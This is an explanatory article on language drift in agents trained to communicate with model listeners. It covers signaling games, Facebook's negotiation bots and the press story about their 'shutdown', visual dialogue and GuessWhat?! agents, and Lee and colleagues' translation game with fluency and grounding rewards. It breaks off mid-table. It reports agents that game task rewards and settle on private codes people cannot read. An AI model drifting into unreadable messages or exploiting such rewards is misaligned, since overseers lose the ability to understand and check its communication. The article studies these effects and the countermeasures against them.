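# Language drift in agents trained to communicate with model listeners

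## Why success with a model listener does not keep language human

Language drift occurs when an artificial agent's messages move away from the human language it began with as developers train it to succeed at a task with another model that reads those messages. The grammar can break down, words can change meaning, or sentences can lose their link to what a reader should conclude from them. Researchers encountered the problem in negotiation and dialogue agents in the second half of the 2010s, and it has reappeared in language models whose messages or reasoning only other models read. Typically, the messages become harder for people to follow as the two models improve at their task.

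A speaker knows something that a listener does not and writes a message, which the listener reads and acts on. In a reference game, for instance, the speaker knows which of three photographs is the target, and the listener has to pick it out from the other two, called distractors. The listener's action then determines a numerical reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, write this as a scenario *o*, a message *m* = *s*(*o*), an action *a* = *r*(*m*) and a reward *R*(*o*, *a*) that both agents receive. Since *R* does not take *m* as an argument, the message affects the reward only through the listener's action. An English sentence and a string of nonsense syllables therefore receive the same reward if the listener picks the same photograph after each.

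The speaker can usually write English before the game begins. In pretraining, developers adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it gives high probability to each next word of human-written text. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁, *c*), where *c* is the context, such as a picture. The text can come from the task itself or from anywhere else, as *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) notes, since its purpose is to give the agents a reasonable starting point. Fine-tuning then trains the speaker on the game's reward, without the human text unless developers put it back in. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, conclude that drift should be expected when optimising a non-linguistic reward.

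### Why the listener is a model

A person could play the listener, and Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, say the ideal source of the training signal is a human who interacts online with the speaker. But training takes many games, and a model listener can answer immediately, as often as needed. Lu and colleagues say that learning from people raises problems of sample complexity (how many interactions the learning takes) and reproducibility, because a second laboratory cannot repeat the training with the same people. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, add that using people is expensive.

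Developers then have to decide whether to train the listener too. A fixed listener keeps the same weights while the speaker trains. A co-trained listener is updated along with the speaker, so each adapts to the other's latest behavior. Co-training is attractive when the listener also has something to learn about the task, but it means that neither model's interpretation of English stays fixed.

### Six codes for three animals

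For example, a co-trained speaker and listener might have three objects to name (a dog, a cat and a horse) and three words. The speaker assigns one word to each object, and the listener learns to map each word back to its object. There are six ways to give each object a different word. The last column shows how many objects a person identifies correctly by reading the words as English.

| Word sent for the dog | for the cat | for the horse | Co-trained listener right | Person right |
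|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| "dog" | "horse" | "cat" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "horse" | "cat" | "dog" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "cat" | "horse" | "dog" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| "horse" | "dog" | "cat" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The person is right 6 times out of 18, or one time in three. With *n* objects and *n* words, the person is right one time in *n* on average, because there are *n*! one-to-one codes and each object keeps its English word in (*n* − 1)! of them. Someone who guessed without reading the message would get the same average score. With ten objects, 3,628,800 codes earn full reward, and one of them is English.

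Game theorists call this a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969 to explain how conventions arise. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, write the payoff as (1/*n*) tr(*PQ*). *P* is a table with a 1 wherever the speaker uses word *j* for object *i*, *Q* is the listener's table from words back to objects, and the trace tr counts the objects the listener identifies correctly. Relabeling the words the same way in both tables leaves the trace unchanged. In a reference game in English, unlike this bare game, the signals already have conventional meanings, as *Reasoning in Reference Games* points out, but the payoff formula does not include those meanings.

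The table does not explain why a pair that starts in the first row would ever leave it. If the speaker alone swaps "dog" and "cat", success falls from three in three to one in three, and training pushes the speaker back. Hofbauer and Huttegger report that, in a standard evolutionary model of the game, players using any full-reward code return to it after a small disturbance. By this argument, a pair that starts with English should keep using it.

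The language is much less safe once there are more strings than meanings. Add a fourth word, "blip", that nobody uses. The listener still has some response to "blip", and the reward doesn't constrain that response because the speaker never sends the word. Suppose the listener picks the dog. The speaker can now drift from "dog" to "blip" for the dog without losing any reward. That leaves "dog" unused, and since all words share the listener's weights, updates made for other messages can shift its response to "dog", say to the cat. The speaker can then start calling the cat "dog". The reward was full at every step, but a person now understands only the word for the horse. Real speakers have far more unused strings to drift into. The one that Lee and colleagues train chooses among about 20,000 word pieces at each position, which makes roughly 10⁴³ possible messages of ten pieces.

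Random variation can also make a language drift, even without spare words. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, analyse a population whose members mostly imitate the most successful communicator and occasionally change their code at random. When these changes are rare, the population almost always agrees on a fully efficient code, but it switches from one such code to another over time. The model has no neural networks or pretraining, so it can't be used to estimate how fast the language of pretrained neural agents would drift.

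Developers fine-tune a pretrained speaker and listener because the pair does not yet succeed often enough. The pair therefore has to change, and few of the changes that would raise the reward require better English.

### What a fixed listener rules out

Suppose the listener in the animal game reads the three words as English and never changes. The six codes then score the same with it as with the person, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so only the English code earns full reward. This large gain is why Lazaridou and colleagues expected less drift from a fixed listener that had learned its responses from human captions.

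The listener's agreement with a person covers only strings like those it was trained on. A typical listener turns the message *u* into a vector *g*(*u*) and each picture *i* into a vector *f*(*i*), scores each picture by the dot product of the two vectors, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, *L*(*t* | *u*) ∝ exp(*f*(*iₜ*)ᵀ *g*(*u*)). This formula has no way to reject a string that isn't a sentence. Every string gets a vector, and the resulting probabilities over the pictures always add up to one.

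Suppose the listener scores "the brown dog" 2 for the target and 0 for each of two distractors. Its probability for the target is then *e*²/(*e*² + 2), about 0.79. If it scores "dog blip blip" 5, 0 and 0, that probability rises to about 0.99. A speaker that minimises −log *L*(*t* | *u*) has a loss of 0.24 with the first message and 0.01 with the second, so training favours the second. The listener's training never penalised this high score, because no human caption contains "dog blip blip". A well-calibrated listener, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, would give each picture equal probability when it received a string so unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift they study to overconfidence on such strings.

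So the fixed listener prevents the speaker from swapping the meanings of English words the listener has learned, but it leaves a very large set of other strings, some of which will work by accident. Trial and error is enough to find them, since fine-tuning consists of trying messages and reinforcing those that earn reward.

### How the reward reaches the speaker

Words are discrete. A small change in the agent's weights slightly changes the probability of "dog", but the agent still sends either "dog" or another word, so one cannot directly differentiate the reward through the message.

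Policy gradient methods avoid the derivative. The speaker samples a message, the listener acts, and the update moves the speaker's weights along (*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(*m* | *o*), which makes the sampled message more likely if its reward *R* was above the baseline *b* and less likely if it was below. The baseline is an estimate of the expected reward, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy. Lazaridou and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, with a reward of 1 for the right picture and −1 for the wrong one. The listener can be a black box or even a person.

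The alternative is to make the message approximately differentiable. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise *g* from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of every word in the vocabulary, divides by a temperature τ and applies a softmax to get *y* = softmax((log *p* + *g*)/τ). The word with the largest entry in *y* is a fair sample from *p*. In the straight-through version, the listener receives only that word, but the backward calculation treats it as if it were the smooth vector *y*, so the gradient of the task loss flows through the listener into the speaker. This requires access to the listener's internals. Lu and colleagues prefer this method as a starting point because policy gradients vary so much from sample to sample, but they still expect drift because it also optimises only for the task.

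### Three kinds of drift, and two rulers

Lazaridou and colleagues came to divide drift into three kinds while testing speakers with human listeners. Two photographs might both show a dog in a garden, with a ball only in the target.

- Structural drift is loss of grammar and fluency. The speaker writes "dog dog ball grass grass". A person may still guess correctly.
- With semantic drift the words no longer mean what they mean to people. "A dog is chasing a cat" is good English and false of both photographs, because this pair has come to use "cat" for balls.
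- Pragmatic drift can leave a message fluent and true. The speaker writes "A dog is in the garden", which fits both photographs, and the model listener picks the right one because the pair has settled on this sentence for the brighter picture. A person can only toss a coin.

BLEU, one of two automatic measures that recur in this literature, compares produced text with a human reference, usually a translation. It calculates what share of the text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, penalises output that is too short, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Against the reference "two dogs run across the grass", the sentence "two dogs run across the table" has shares of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and scores 76. "A pair of dogs sprint over a lawn" has one word in common with the reference and scores 0. In practice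 researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces this problem, but Lee and colleagues still caution that BLEU mainly measures surface form. A score can fall because an agent's English has deteriorated or only because its wording has changed.

Log-likelihood can be computed without a reference text. A language model trained on human text assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms measures how ordinary the message is as English. Three words with probability 0.1 each give −6.9. If one of them has probability 0.0001 instead, the total drops to −13.8. Longer messages get lower totals just because they have more words, so messages of different lengths must be compared with care. The total measures fluency, not whether the message fits what the speaker is describing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that sends "democracy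 is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion, a sentence any language model would score as fluent. A model that also takes the image as input can compute the probability of the message given the image, which catches much semantic drift.

None of these measures detects pragmatic drift. "A dog is in the garden" is a likely English sentence, is likely given the photograph, and may match a human caption word for word. But the measures don't take the other photograph into account, and the fault lies in how the model listener interprets the sentence when it has both. To find the fault, one has to give the same message to a person and compare the two interpretations.

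### Private conventions

People who talk to each other regularly also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow. Two colleagues who keep having to mention the same broken printer will soon call it something short that means nothing to a visitor. Psychologists call such agreements conceptual pacts, and Lazaridou and colleagues use the term for what their co-trained agents form. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, also compares what such agents do to the slow change of human languages, since in both cases speakers adapt to one another and settle on conventions. Drift and healthy language use share this mechanism but differ in who can understand the result.

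According to *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, signals work only if a population agrees on how to produce and interpret them. When that population is a group of colleagues, a visitor can ask them what they mean. When a speaker model's language has drifted, the rest of the population may be a single listener model. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the same problem in a setting without language. Robots that train together to avoid collisions can settle on swerving left or swerving right. Either choice works perfectly within the group but fails when a robot trained elsewhere arrives with the other habit. A person who reads a drifted message is like that outside robot, because the person expects English and the models have settled on something else.

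## First cases in negotiation and visual dialogue, 2016–2018

In 2016 and 2017 several groups trained pairs of agents that started with no human language, so they had none to drift from. The agents had to agree on meanings for initially meaningless symbols by playing a game together. Some of the papers reported codes that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined when such codes emerge.

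Kottur and colleagues used a game with 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees one object. A questioning agent has to report two of its attributes, such as color and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it isn't. The researchers trained pairs of agents with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

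With 64 symbols each, the agents succeeded on every training object. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, such as 14 followed by 31 for the filled red triangle. It had no pairs for objects outside the training set, and success on unseen objects was 25.6%, compared with about 6% for blind guessing among the 16 possible answers. Kottur and colleagues then limited the questioner to three symbols and the answerer to twelve, one for each attribute value. The agents still didn't use one symbol per value. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first, and success on unseen objects rose only to 38.5%.

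Symbols acquired stable meanings only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used X to ask for color and Y to ask for shape, and the answerer's 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y. This pair of agents solved 74.4% of the unseen objects. All three codes had scored 100% on the training objects, so the reward alone could not favor the one with reusable parts. That code still had no connection to human words, so a person would need a table to read it.

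Pretraining on human dialogue gives the agents words that combine and that people already understand. The next experiments started from there.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player privately assigns values to the items, and the total value of all the items is 10 for each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. After the conversation, each player separately enters the deal it thinks they made. If the entries conflict, both get zero. After ten turns, the players may give up for zero points each.

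The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave a recurrent neural network one player's values for the items and trained it to predict the dialogue word by word from that player's point of view, along with the final division of the items. The network learned to write fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily.

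During fine-tuning with REINFORCE, the agent negotiated with a partner model. The term γ^(*T*−*t*)(*r* − μ) weighted the update for each word the agent had written, making the word more likely if the agent scored above its average and less likely if it scored below. Here *r* is the agent's final score, μ is the running average of past scores, *T* − *t* is the number of words left in the dialogue and γ is 0.95. A word written 20 words before the end received about 36% of the weight of the last one.

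Lewis and colleagues at first let both models learn, and report that this "led to divergence from human language", though they do not measure how far the language moved. The two players compete for the items, but they share an interest in entering the same deal, and any code that both understand helps them do so. In response, the researchers kept the partner fixed as the original imitation model and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had also alternated game training with supervised training in a reference game.

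They also tried a planning method called rollouts. The agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation after each, and sends the message with the highest expected score. The method works with either the imitation model or the fine-tuned one. The table gives the average score out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

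| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals with the model | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the model it had trained with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues nonetheless write that their reinforcement-trained agents outperform the supervised ones in negotiations with humans. That is true of the deals that people accepted, where the average rises from 6.2 for the supervised agent to 6.4 with reinforcement learning, and to 8.0 when planning is added. But people walked away from the reinforcement-trained agents more often, and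 when those failures are counted, both score slightly below the supervised agent without planning. Only the supervised agent with planning scored higher than that baseline.

Most of this loss came from how the agents bargained, not from language drift in the narrow sense. They bargained harder, and people often refused a deal rather than give in, which the simulated partner rarely did. The agents also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, a tactic that worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

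One habit does belong under pragmatic drift. The agent that combined both methods would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because, in the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come near the end, and the other person rarely goes on bargaining. A model trained on those dialogues would therefore tend to treat the words as a sign that the negotiation is over, whatever follows them. The agent had found a use of ordinary English words that worked on its model partner, even though that partner was fixed.

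The automatic measures gave mixed results. Perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word of human text as a number of equally likely choices, rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, a small move away from human dialogue. Lewis and colleagues also had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the rank of the one a person had actually sent. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average rank, from 522 to 518, while planning moved the human message down to 844. Planning doesn't change the network's weights, so this shift came from selecting messages by their expected score. The shift may not be a loss of English, since, as the researchers point out, an agent can differ from people because it has chosen to say something else.

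### The story of the shutdown

At the end of July 2017, news outlets around the world covered this work. Gizmodo collected headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Reports quoted lines from the drifted dialogues, such as "you i i i everything else", which appeared under the headline of The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking*, Facebook had supplied samples to the magazine Fast Co. Design.

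Facebook's researchers had only reprogrammed the system, not shut it down in alarm, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), which traces how the story changed as it spread. They had made the change weeks before the story spread. The paper had described the fixed partner in June, and World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that month that the researchers had adjusted their model. Mike Lewis explained the reason to Fast Company: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", as The Logical Indian reported in *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?*. His co-author Dhruv Batra called the coverage irresponsible in a post on 31 July and said that nothing alarming was taking place, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible'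 Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) argued that the bots were hardly speaking a language. The published fragments alone aren't enough to judge this claim, because the only way to test it is to check how the co-trained partner responds to them.

### Two agents talking about a picture

Batra also worked on an experiment in which both agents learned and their English apparently survived. In Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an answering agent sees a photograph while a questioning agent sees only a one-sentence caption. They exchange ten questions and answers. After each exchange the questioner predicts a vector *ŷ* that summarises the visual content of the hidden photograph, whose true vector is *y*. The reward for round *t* is the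 reduction in the distance between the two,

*rₜ* = ℓ(*ŷₜ₋₁*, *y*) − ℓ(*ŷₜ*, *y*).

An exchange that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. Over a whole dialogue, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is the distance before the first question minus the distance after the last answer. The agents have to use words from an English vocabulary because the answerer could ignore the questions and send *y* if they could exchange vectors.

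Das and colleagues first trained both agents to imitate human dialogues about 68,000 photographs, then introduced reinforcement learning gradually. At first, the agents imitated people for the first nine rounds of each dialogue and learned from reward only in the tenth. Each further pass through the data switched one more round from imitation to reward, until no imitation was left. After ten rounds of dialogue, the reinforcement-trained agents scored more than three percentile points higher than the imitation-only agents at identifying photographs in a test set of about 9,500. They also gave fewer evasive answers. The imitation-only answerer tended to say "I can't see", while the reinforcement-trained one might say "It is hard to tell but I think it's black".

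To test whether people could follow the dialogues, Das and colleagues showed them to human readers and asked them to find the right photograph among 16. Its average rank was 3.70 with dialogues from the imitation agents and 2.73 with dialogues from the trained agents. They conclude that the agents "do not deviate off English". The test supports the claim that people could extract more information from the trained agents' dialogues, but it is weaker evidence about grammar.

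Co-training spoiled the language in the negotiation game but not in the visual dialogue experiment. The slow transition and the reward after every exchange may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate a cause.

### Replacing one of the agents with a person

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, paired people with the answering agent. In each game, a person asked the agent nine questions about a hidden photograph, then clicked on photographs from a pool of similar ones until they found the right one. Some people played with the agent trained only by imitation, and others with the version trained further by Das and colleagues' method. The study covered 560 games, and players earned bonuses for good guesses.

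People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation answerer and 7.19 with the reinforcement-trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). Players also did not rate the two answerers differently for accuracy, fluency or any of four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when models play with each other does not seem to predict progress when they play with people.

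Their own comparison with model questioners makes that conclusion less secure. The figures are average numbers of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | With the imitation answerer | With the reinforcement-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation model | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing the imitation questioner with the trained one reduces the number of guesses by 0.9 with the imitation answerer and by 0.6 with the trained answerer. Replacing the answerer reduces it by at most 0.3, and not at all once the questioner is trained. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the questioner, the agent that the human players replaced. The answerer had improved too little for people to benefit much, so the null result doesn't show whether its language had drifted.

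This also resolves the apparent conflict with the earlier human test, in which people read the trained questioner's questions as well as the answers. So the gains between models carried over to people who read the whole conversation, but not to people who had to ask the questions themselves. For future work, Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose testing the trained questioner with human answerers.

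### "Is cat?"

The most quoted example of structural drift comes from a related game called GuessWhat?!, in which a questioner has to find one object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. A model called the oracle answers, and another called the guesser picks an object based on the dialogue. Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, trained all three models on human games. They then kept the oracle and guesser fixed and trained the questioner with REINFORCE, giving it a reward of 1 if the guesser chose correctly and 0 otherwise. On new pictures, the questioner's success rose from 45% to 62% of the human rate.

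Lu and colleagues cite this work for the change from "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". The samples that Strub and colleagues print do not include "is cat?", and "Is it a cat ?" appears there intact. But they do include "Is a glove ?" and "Is in the middle?", which have lost words in the same way. Questions averaged 4.0 tokens (words or punctuation marks) after training, compared with 7.1 for the imitation model when it searched for its most probable question. When both models sampled words at random, the vocabulary used on the test pictures fell from 2,893 words to 1,194.

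Strub and colleagues did not penalize long questions. "Is a glove ?" could survive training simply because a fixed oracle that responds to "glove" gives the same answer without the "it". Some of the shortening happened without any loss of grammar, because the trained questioner also tended to ask simple questions about an object's category or position, which the oracle was more likely to answer correctly. For example, "Is it left?" is grammatical and shorter than a question about the woman with the red umbrella.

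Later in 2017 Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), trained both sides of the same game on a shared reward. Success rose significantly, and they reported a "language drifting problem", which they proposed to treat by engineering the reward. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tried social pressure instead. People keep to a common language partly because they have to talk to many others, so the researchers trained each visual dialogue agent with several partners. A shorthand that only one partner understands then becomes a liability with the rest. Human judges found the resulting dialogues more relevant and coherent, and performance on the task did not suffer. (Havrylov and Titov had meanwhile tried a KL penalty in a reference game.)

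Zhu and colleagues also concluded that success rates were not enough and that such games needed measures of meaning. The available measures, such as average question length, vocabulary, perplexity and number of guesses, described whole sets of dialogues. They could not show how far a particular message had drifted from what a person would have written, because a dialogue has no single correct next line. If an agent asks for the hats where a human asked for the books, it may be misusing the word or correctly requesting a different item. To distinguish the two, researchers needed a task that fixes the meaning of each message in advance and provides a human wording for comparison.

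## The translation game and grounding in images, 2019

In Lee and colleagues' translation game, two agents translate a caption from French into German by way of English. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The listener sees only the English and translates it into German, and the reward depends only on the German. The French sentence determines what the English message should mean, and a human English caption for the same picture shows how a person would have put it.

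The sentences come from Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in English, French and German. Training uses the French and German captions, and the English ones are only for scoring. French-to-English BLEU measures language drift by comparing the speaker's message with the human English caption. French-to-German BLEU measures success at the game by comparing the listener's output with the human German caption.

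The speaker decides only how to word the content it is given, so a drop in its English score can't come from a new strategy, as it could in a negotiation. The score can still drop because of a harmless paraphrase, since each photograph has only one English caption to compare the speaker's wording with.

### How the two models train

Both models are small recurrent networks with a single layer of 256 units. They use attention, which weighs the input words differently for each output word. Lee and colleagues pretrained the models separately on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, one to translate French to English and the other English to German. On held-out talks, they scored 34.05 and 21.94 BLEU, respectively. On Multi30k, whose photo captions use different vocabulary from the talks, the speaker's English scored 27.18. The German at the end of the chain scored only 16.30, which left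 plenty of room for fine-tuning to improve it.

During fine-tuning the speaker samples an English message *m* for a French sentence, and receives the reward

*R* = log *p_B*(De | *m*),

where De is the human German caption and *p_B* is the probability that the listener assigns to it after reading *m*. Suppose the caption has ten words. If the listener gives each of them a probability of 0.2 after one message and 0.3 after another, the rewards are 10 × ln 0.2 = −16.1 and 10 × ln 0.3 = −12.0. With a baseline of −14, REINFORCE makes the first message less likely and the second more likely.

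The speaker's full objective is a sum over the positions *t* in the message:

Σ [ α₁ (*R* − *bₜ*) log *p*(*mₜ* | *m*₁ … *mₜ*₋₁, Fr) + α₂ *Hₜ* − α₃ (*R* − *bₜ*)² ].

The first term is the REINFORCE update. The second term keeps the speaker trying alternatives by favoring a high *Hₜ*, the entropy of the speaker's probabilities for the next word. This entropy is high when many words are about equally likely. The third term trains a small network to predict the reward, and the network's prediction *bₜ* is the baseline. Lee and colleagues chose the weights α by trying different values.

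The listener trains at the same time by supervised learning. It maximises Σ log *p*(De*ₜ* | De₁ … De*ₜ*₋₁, *m*), with the speaker's message *m* as the input and the human German caption as the correct answer.

The German stays close to human German because the listener is trained on human captions at every step. The English has no such constraint. If the speaker happens to write "punk" for a child, the listener's loss trains it to translate "punk" as "Kind", the German for child, so the speaker gets a higher reward the next time it writes "punk" for a child.

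Lee and colleagues also had to limit each English message to the length of its French source. The speaker gained nothing by ending a sentence and tended to send the same token over and over. This repetition would have lowered the English BLEU score whatever came before it.

### Better German, worse English

The table gives BLEU scores on the Multi30k test captions. The scores for the jointly trained pair are averages over three training runs.

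| System | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, no fine-tuning | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Fixed speaker, fine-tuned listener | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Speaker and listener fine-tuned together | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Direct French-to-German model, no English | – | 30.73 |

Fine-tuning both models raised the German score by 8.2 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. Training only the listener, with the speaker fixed, raised the German score by 6.1 points, so most of the German improvement didn't require any change in the English. Training the speaker as well added 2.1 points.

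The direct model has the same architecture and size as the agents and trains on the French and German captions without an English step. Lee and colleagues treat its score of 30.73 as the upper limit for this amount of data. They also gave the pretrained listener several candidate English translations of each sentence instead of one, but this raised the German score only from 16.30 to 16.95, so extra wordings helped the listener less than training on captions did.

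Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to the German score on a separate development set. The English scores therefore describe each pair near its best German performance and don't include any decay that further training might have caused. English scores had already fallen by more than half by then.

### Tables, punks and missing words

One photograph shows an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. After fine-tuning, the speaker described it as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The listener's German sentence begins with "ein älterer mann" (an older man), although the message lacks the word "man" and a person would have had trouble inferring it. The German sentence then describes him as wearing a black shirt instead of a jacket.

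About 35% of the tokens in the fine-tuned speaker's messages repeated a token from the same message, compared with 13% for the pretrained speaker. Yet fine-tuning increased the number of different tokens the speaker used across the development set from 2,867 to 3,197. The GuessWhat?! questioner, by contrast, lost more than half its vocabulary during fine-tuning, so vocabulary size alone is a poor indicator of drift.

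The growth came with a flatter distribution of word frequencies. The speaker used the most common English words much less often than people do, probably because words like "the" do little to distinguish one caption from another. Lee and colleagues also found that when the human reference contained "to", the speaker produced it only 22% of the time. For full stops, the figure was 36%. They suggest that the listener relies mostly on content words, so the speaker can make grammatical mistakes without losing much reward.

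Some words changed their meaning outright. In one trained model, "punk" came to mean "child". The speaker described a child on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced a German sentence identical to the human caption, "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen". The human English contains "child" in 35 development set examples, and the speaker wrote "punk" in 15 of them. None of the training data used "punk" for a child, so the two models must have developed this meaning during fine-tuning.

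But the drifted language, which was hard for people to understand, was also ambiguous to the listener that had trained with it. A second message, describing a toddler eating a snack at a table, began "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The listener's translation correctly included the child and the table but had the child reading a book. In another case, the speaker wrote "talking talking a coach", and the listener translated the coach as a player.

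### A reward for fluency

The first countermeasure adds a reward for messages that are probable as English:

*R* = log *p_B*(De | *m*) + β log *p*_LM(*m*).

Here *p*_LM is the probability of the message under a separate language model, and β sets the weight of fluency relative to translation. A KL penalty includes the same likelihood term but also rewards variety in the messages. The speaker gets one fluency reward for the entire sentence. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the reward word by word, but this worked less well, possibly because training then favored fluency over translation.

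They compared four language models with the same small recurrent architecture. They trained one on WikiText103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, one on the English photo captions in MS COCO, one on those in Flickr30k, and one on all three collections.

The Wikipedia model raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63, and the MS COCO model raised it to 25.05. The German score also rose, to 26.88 and 27.66 respectively, so the speaker had drifted into a code that produced worse German than English would have. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added rewards, which leave the pair a smaller, more stable space of messages.

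A fluency reward can't stop words from changing meaning, because the term log *p*_LM(*m*) doesn't depend on the French sentence or the photograph. If "a man is sitting on a rock" and "a woman is sitting on a rock" are equally probable English sentences, a speaker that always swaps "man" and "woman" gets the same fluency reward as one that uses them correctly. If the listener has learned the swap too, the translation reward is also the same. Lee and colleagues found some swapped words in models trained with the fluency reward, but fewer than in models trained without it.

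The learning curves also show that more fluent messages can preserve less meaning. Messages from agents trained with the fluency reward alone were slightly more probable as English than those from agents also rewarded for matching the photograph, but they had less in common with the human captions. In the old man example, the fluency reward brought back "a old man in a jacket" but dropped the jacket's color, so the German lost it too.

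The reward also introduced faults. The safest way to raise a message's likelihood is to use common tokens, and the speaker overused them. Its vocabulary on Multi30k shrank to 2,438 tokens, well below the pretrained speaker's. In a ranking by Lee and colleagues, the quotation mark became the speaker's second most frequent token, while in human text it came near the bottom of the same list. The speaker would add two or three quotation marks in a row after the full stop of an otherwise normal caption. Quotation marks are rare in photo captions but common in the text used to train many language models. Once a sentence is complete, adding a token to which the language model assigns a high probability hardly lowers the reward, so a speaker with no other reason to stop can fill the remaining space with quotation marks.

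### A reward for matching the photograph

The second countermeasure ties the message to the photograph that the French sentence describes. The speaker never sees the photograph. It affects only the reward:

*R* = log *p_B*(De | *m*) + β′ log *p_G*(Img | *m*).

The added term is high when a separate grounding model scores the photograph as a good match for the English message. Lee and colleagues write the term as a log-probability but also describe it as a ranking loss. In the combined version, the speaker receives both the fluency reward and the grounding reward.

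Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*, describe the type of grounding model used here. As in a typical listener, the dot product of two vectors gives the similarity *s*(*i*, *c*) of a photograph *i* and a caption *c*. Training takes a matching pair and looks for the most similar wrong caption *c*′ and the most similar wrong photograph *i*′ in the current batch. It then minimises

[α + *s*(*i*, *c*′) − *s*(*i*, *c*)]₊ + [α + *s*(*i*′, *c*) − *s*(*i*, *c*)]₊,

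where [*x*]₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. With a margin α of 0.2, a correct pair with similarity 0.6 and a wrong photograph with similarity 0.5 give a loss of 0.1 in the second term. The loss disappears once the correct photograph is ahead by 0.2.

This reward can catch a speaker using "punk" for "child", because the grounding model learned its English from human captions before the game began and is unlikely to associate "punk" with photographs of ordinary children. In effect, Lee and colleagues added a fixed listener alongside the co-trained one. They found no such substitutions in the messages of speakers trained with both rewards.

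The next table gives the BLEU scores with and without grounding for each language model.

| Text behind the fluency reward | English, no grounding | English, with grounding | German, no grounding | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluency reward | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
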